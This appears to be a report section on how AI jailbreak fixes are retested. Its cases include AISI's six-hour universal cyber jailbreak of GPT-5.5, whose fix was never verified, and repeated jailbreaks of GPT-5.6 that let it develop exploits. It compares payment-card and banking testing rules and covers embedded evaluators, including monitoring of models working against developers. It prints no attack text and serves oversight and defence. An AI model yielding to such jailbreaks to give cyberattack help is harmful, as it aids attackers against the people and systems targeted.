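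A fresh internal team avoids both the finder's habits and the designer's stake, but it needs time to learn the attack, and its managers may want the product to launch. An outside body is most useful when customers or regulators will rely on the result, for the same reason that an auditor shouldn't vouch for accounts it helped to prepare. However, an outside body can test only the version it receives. The roles can also overlap, as when the UK's AISI retests a system it has already broken and is both the outside body and the original finder.

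### The unverified fix in GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. AISI had tested the safeguards against cyberattack requests and found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. It drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked because of what OpenAI calls a configuration issue in the version it provided.

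OpenAI also describes separate campaigns by other outside red teamers. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. A hurried reader could conclude that someone had confirmed the fix for AISI's jailbreak, but none of OpenAI's statements goes that far:

| OpenAI's statement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
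| AISI's jailbreak worked on every query supplied | Experts could defeat the earlier safeguards across OpenAI's own list of forbidden requests within a day | Whether it worked on other requests, and how long a less skilled attacker would need |
| OpenAI updated the safeguards | The defences changed after AISI's report | Whether the changes stop AISI's jailbreak |
| AISI couldn't verify the final configuration | AISI had no valid result for that configuration | Whether the fix works |
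| The final configuration blocked the other campaigns' verified high-severity jailbreaks | Those known attacks no longer worked | AISI's jailbreak, attacks with a lower rating, and new attacks |

The last statement describes a replay test. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were or how many times testers tried each one, so "all" could mean three attacks or three hundred. OpenAI also says the campaigns confirmed that later configurations were more robust against jailbreak strategies seen earlier. That suggests some testing beyond the exact recorded prompts, but "more robust" can also describe a defence that still fails fairly often.

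Because the result is missing, the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes were worth making, though the fix may have worked. AISI had already built the attack, so replaying it on the right version might have taken much less than the original six hours. An adaptive attack would have taken longer.

The tester and developer could guard against this kind of mishap with a short check before the test. Each would send their own copy of the system the same few requests that the new defence should block. If the results differed, they would find the problem within minutes. OpenAI hasn't explained what the configuration issue was, so this check might not have caught it.

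### Later OpenAI models

For GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. AISI verified the fixes in a demanding way, by attacking each improved version anew. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and didn't appear to make it less capable.

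OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" AISI had reported, and that AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI reports no AISI test of the last set of changes, and doesn't say in its account of AISI's work whether AISI ever replayed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak on a corrected version.

OpenAI's own follow-up test had a much better result. The company's automated search had found a universal jailbreak that hardly affected the model's skill. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded 10% of the time, which fell to 0% after OpenAI added more defences.

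The 0% result applies only to that one attack. AISI was free to invent others, and it again had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would think the safeguards were far stronger than a reader who saw both.

AISI's work on newer models mostly doesn't test whether fixes work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well others can monitor it. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of what those models and GPT-5.6 Sol could do against a simulated company network. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for these tests, so they measure the danger the safeguards have to contain, not whether a repaired safeguard contains it.

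### Rules for payment cards and banks

If the pharmacy takes card payments, it already has to retest security fixes under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4 requires a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the relevant systems, at least once a year and after any significant change. The business must fix the exploitable weaknesses according to the risk they pose, then repeat the test to verify the fixes.

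PCI DSS allows the tester to be a qualified employee or an outsider, but requires organisational independence, which in practice means the tester can't be one of the people who manage the systems under test. It doesn't require a new tester for the repeat test, so the person who found the flaw can also check the fix. The standard was written for conventional computer systems, so a similar rule for chatbots would also have to specify how many times to try the attack and require testing variants of it.

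European banks face a more elaborate procedure. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Testers attack the firm's live systems, imitating the criminals or hostile states most likely to target it. TIBER-EU, a framework from the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks, sets out how to run these tests and now follows DORA's requirements.

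The attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the firm's defenders normally don't know about it. Afterwards the red team and the blue team each write a report, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack they go through their actions together. This session is called a replay, but it reconstructs what happened rather than testing a fix. The two teams also hold a purple-teaming exercise, where they can explore weaknesses from the test and attacks that the red team had no chance to try. They meet only after the attack, so working together can't make the testers more lenient during it. The firm then sends the authorities a remediation plan with the causes of the weaknesses, the planned repairs and the people responsible for them.

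DORA requires the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, to use outside testers every time. Other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test. The rules on who checks the repairs are less strict. Firms must have internal methods for confirming that they have fully dealt with every weakness found in testing, but the red team doesn't have to attack the repaired systems before the exercise closes, and the next full test may be three years away.

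### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories are expected to use mitigations that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. They are also expected to evaluate whether the mitigations work as planned, how far someone could get around them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

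The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to doing their own evaluations. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and can't find a suitable evaluator. They must also update their report to the regulator when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A newly found universal jailbreak could well be such a reason.

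| | Who attacks | What follows a finding | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | A qualified employee or outsider, independent of the people who run the system | Correction according to risk | An independent tester, by repeating the penetration testing |
| DORA and TIBER-EU | Outsiders, with limited exceptions | Joint replay and purple teaming, then a remediation plan | The firm, by its own validation methods |
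| EU code | The developer and usually also outsiders | Stronger mitigations if the risk is unacceptable | The developer, and possibly outsiders as part of a wider evaluation |

Of these, only PCI DSS requires an independent tester to try again before a repair counts as finished, a rule that would have exposed the gap in GPT-5.5. The EU code sets a better standard for what to test, since it covers circumvention as well as known attacks. But a developer could meet that standard with a thorough evaluation before release and never ask an outsider to retest a particular fix. The code wouldn't apply to the pharmacy unless it developed such a model itself.

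### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025, government testers worked with both companies from outside. Since September 2026, both companies have begun letting independent evaluators work inside them. If their job includes verifying fixes, these evaluators could do so with far better access than ordinary outsiders have.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

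METR's task is to assess risk, which could include checking whether a fix worked but doesn't have to. Anthropic gave the consulting firm Accenture a more relevant task. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming models and testing their safeguards as part of the work. It doesn't mention retesting after fixes, though that would fit easily. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

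OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The first assessments cover the alignment of models during training and internal use, and the safeguards for that stage, according to the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These safeguards are mostly systems that would catch a model working against its developer, whereas AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak got past defences against human misuse. The tasks announced for the four organisations don't include checking the repair of such a jailbreak.

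METR comes closest to running a follow-up test. It has already stress-tested an OpenAI monitoring system and has a preliminary agreement to assess monitoring again. The second assessment would be a follow-up test if it reran the attacks that beat the monitor in the first. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is closer to helping with the fix, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements.

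The publication terms would affect what the public could learn from a follow-up test:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public that a fix had failed on an unreleased model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.
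- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a fix had never reached the phone app, Apollo would have to test the app or ask OpenAI to confirm it. It may disclose a refusal to confirm.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and explain that the redactions mattered. A report on a jailbreak fix has to leave out the attack anyway, but it could still describe the test conditions.

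Critics consider OpenAI's terms too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. A tester with the live product doesn't need to talk to staff to find out whether a fix works. Those conversations are mostly useful for learning what changed and where the fix is running.

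### What independent verification costs

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives out 40 doses a week, the developers have a filter ready, and an outside firm needs three weeks to test it. If the pharmacy holds the filter back until the test is over, customers get another 120 doses. The pharmacy should usually install the filter at once and keep the finding open until the firm has finished. It should wait for the test if the fix itself might do serious harm, for example by blocking warnings about overdoses.

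Waiting makes more sense before a launch, because customers aren't yet exposed to the product. The developer then bears the delay, and is more tempted to skip the last retest as the launch date approaches. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testers who start earlier would already know the system when the last fix arrives, and could spend the final days attacking that fix.

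Sharing a system with testers also gives attackers another target, because an outside body that verifies jailbreak fixes holds working attacks and perhaps the design of the defences. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

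Developers can reduce this risk by giving testers only the access each test requires. To replay an attack, a tester needs the recorded attack and the live product. A tester needs to know how the defence works only for an adaptive attack, and can study the documents on the developer's machines, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), measures under discussion in October included having the companies' employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but reduce the availability of experts, who are already scarce. It would also make it harder for a tester who had broken one company's fix to check whether a competitor's fix had the same flaw.

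Expert time is limited at the pharmacy too. If it closes ten findings a month and each gets two days of adaptive attack, that takes 20 working days, or roughly one full-time tester. A program can run the replays. The pharmacy could reserve adaptive attacks for the three most serious findings and two of the other seven, picked at random by somebody outside the development team. This would take ten days, and the developers couldn't predict which of the less serious fixes would get an adaptive attack. Each of those seven would have about a 29% chance.
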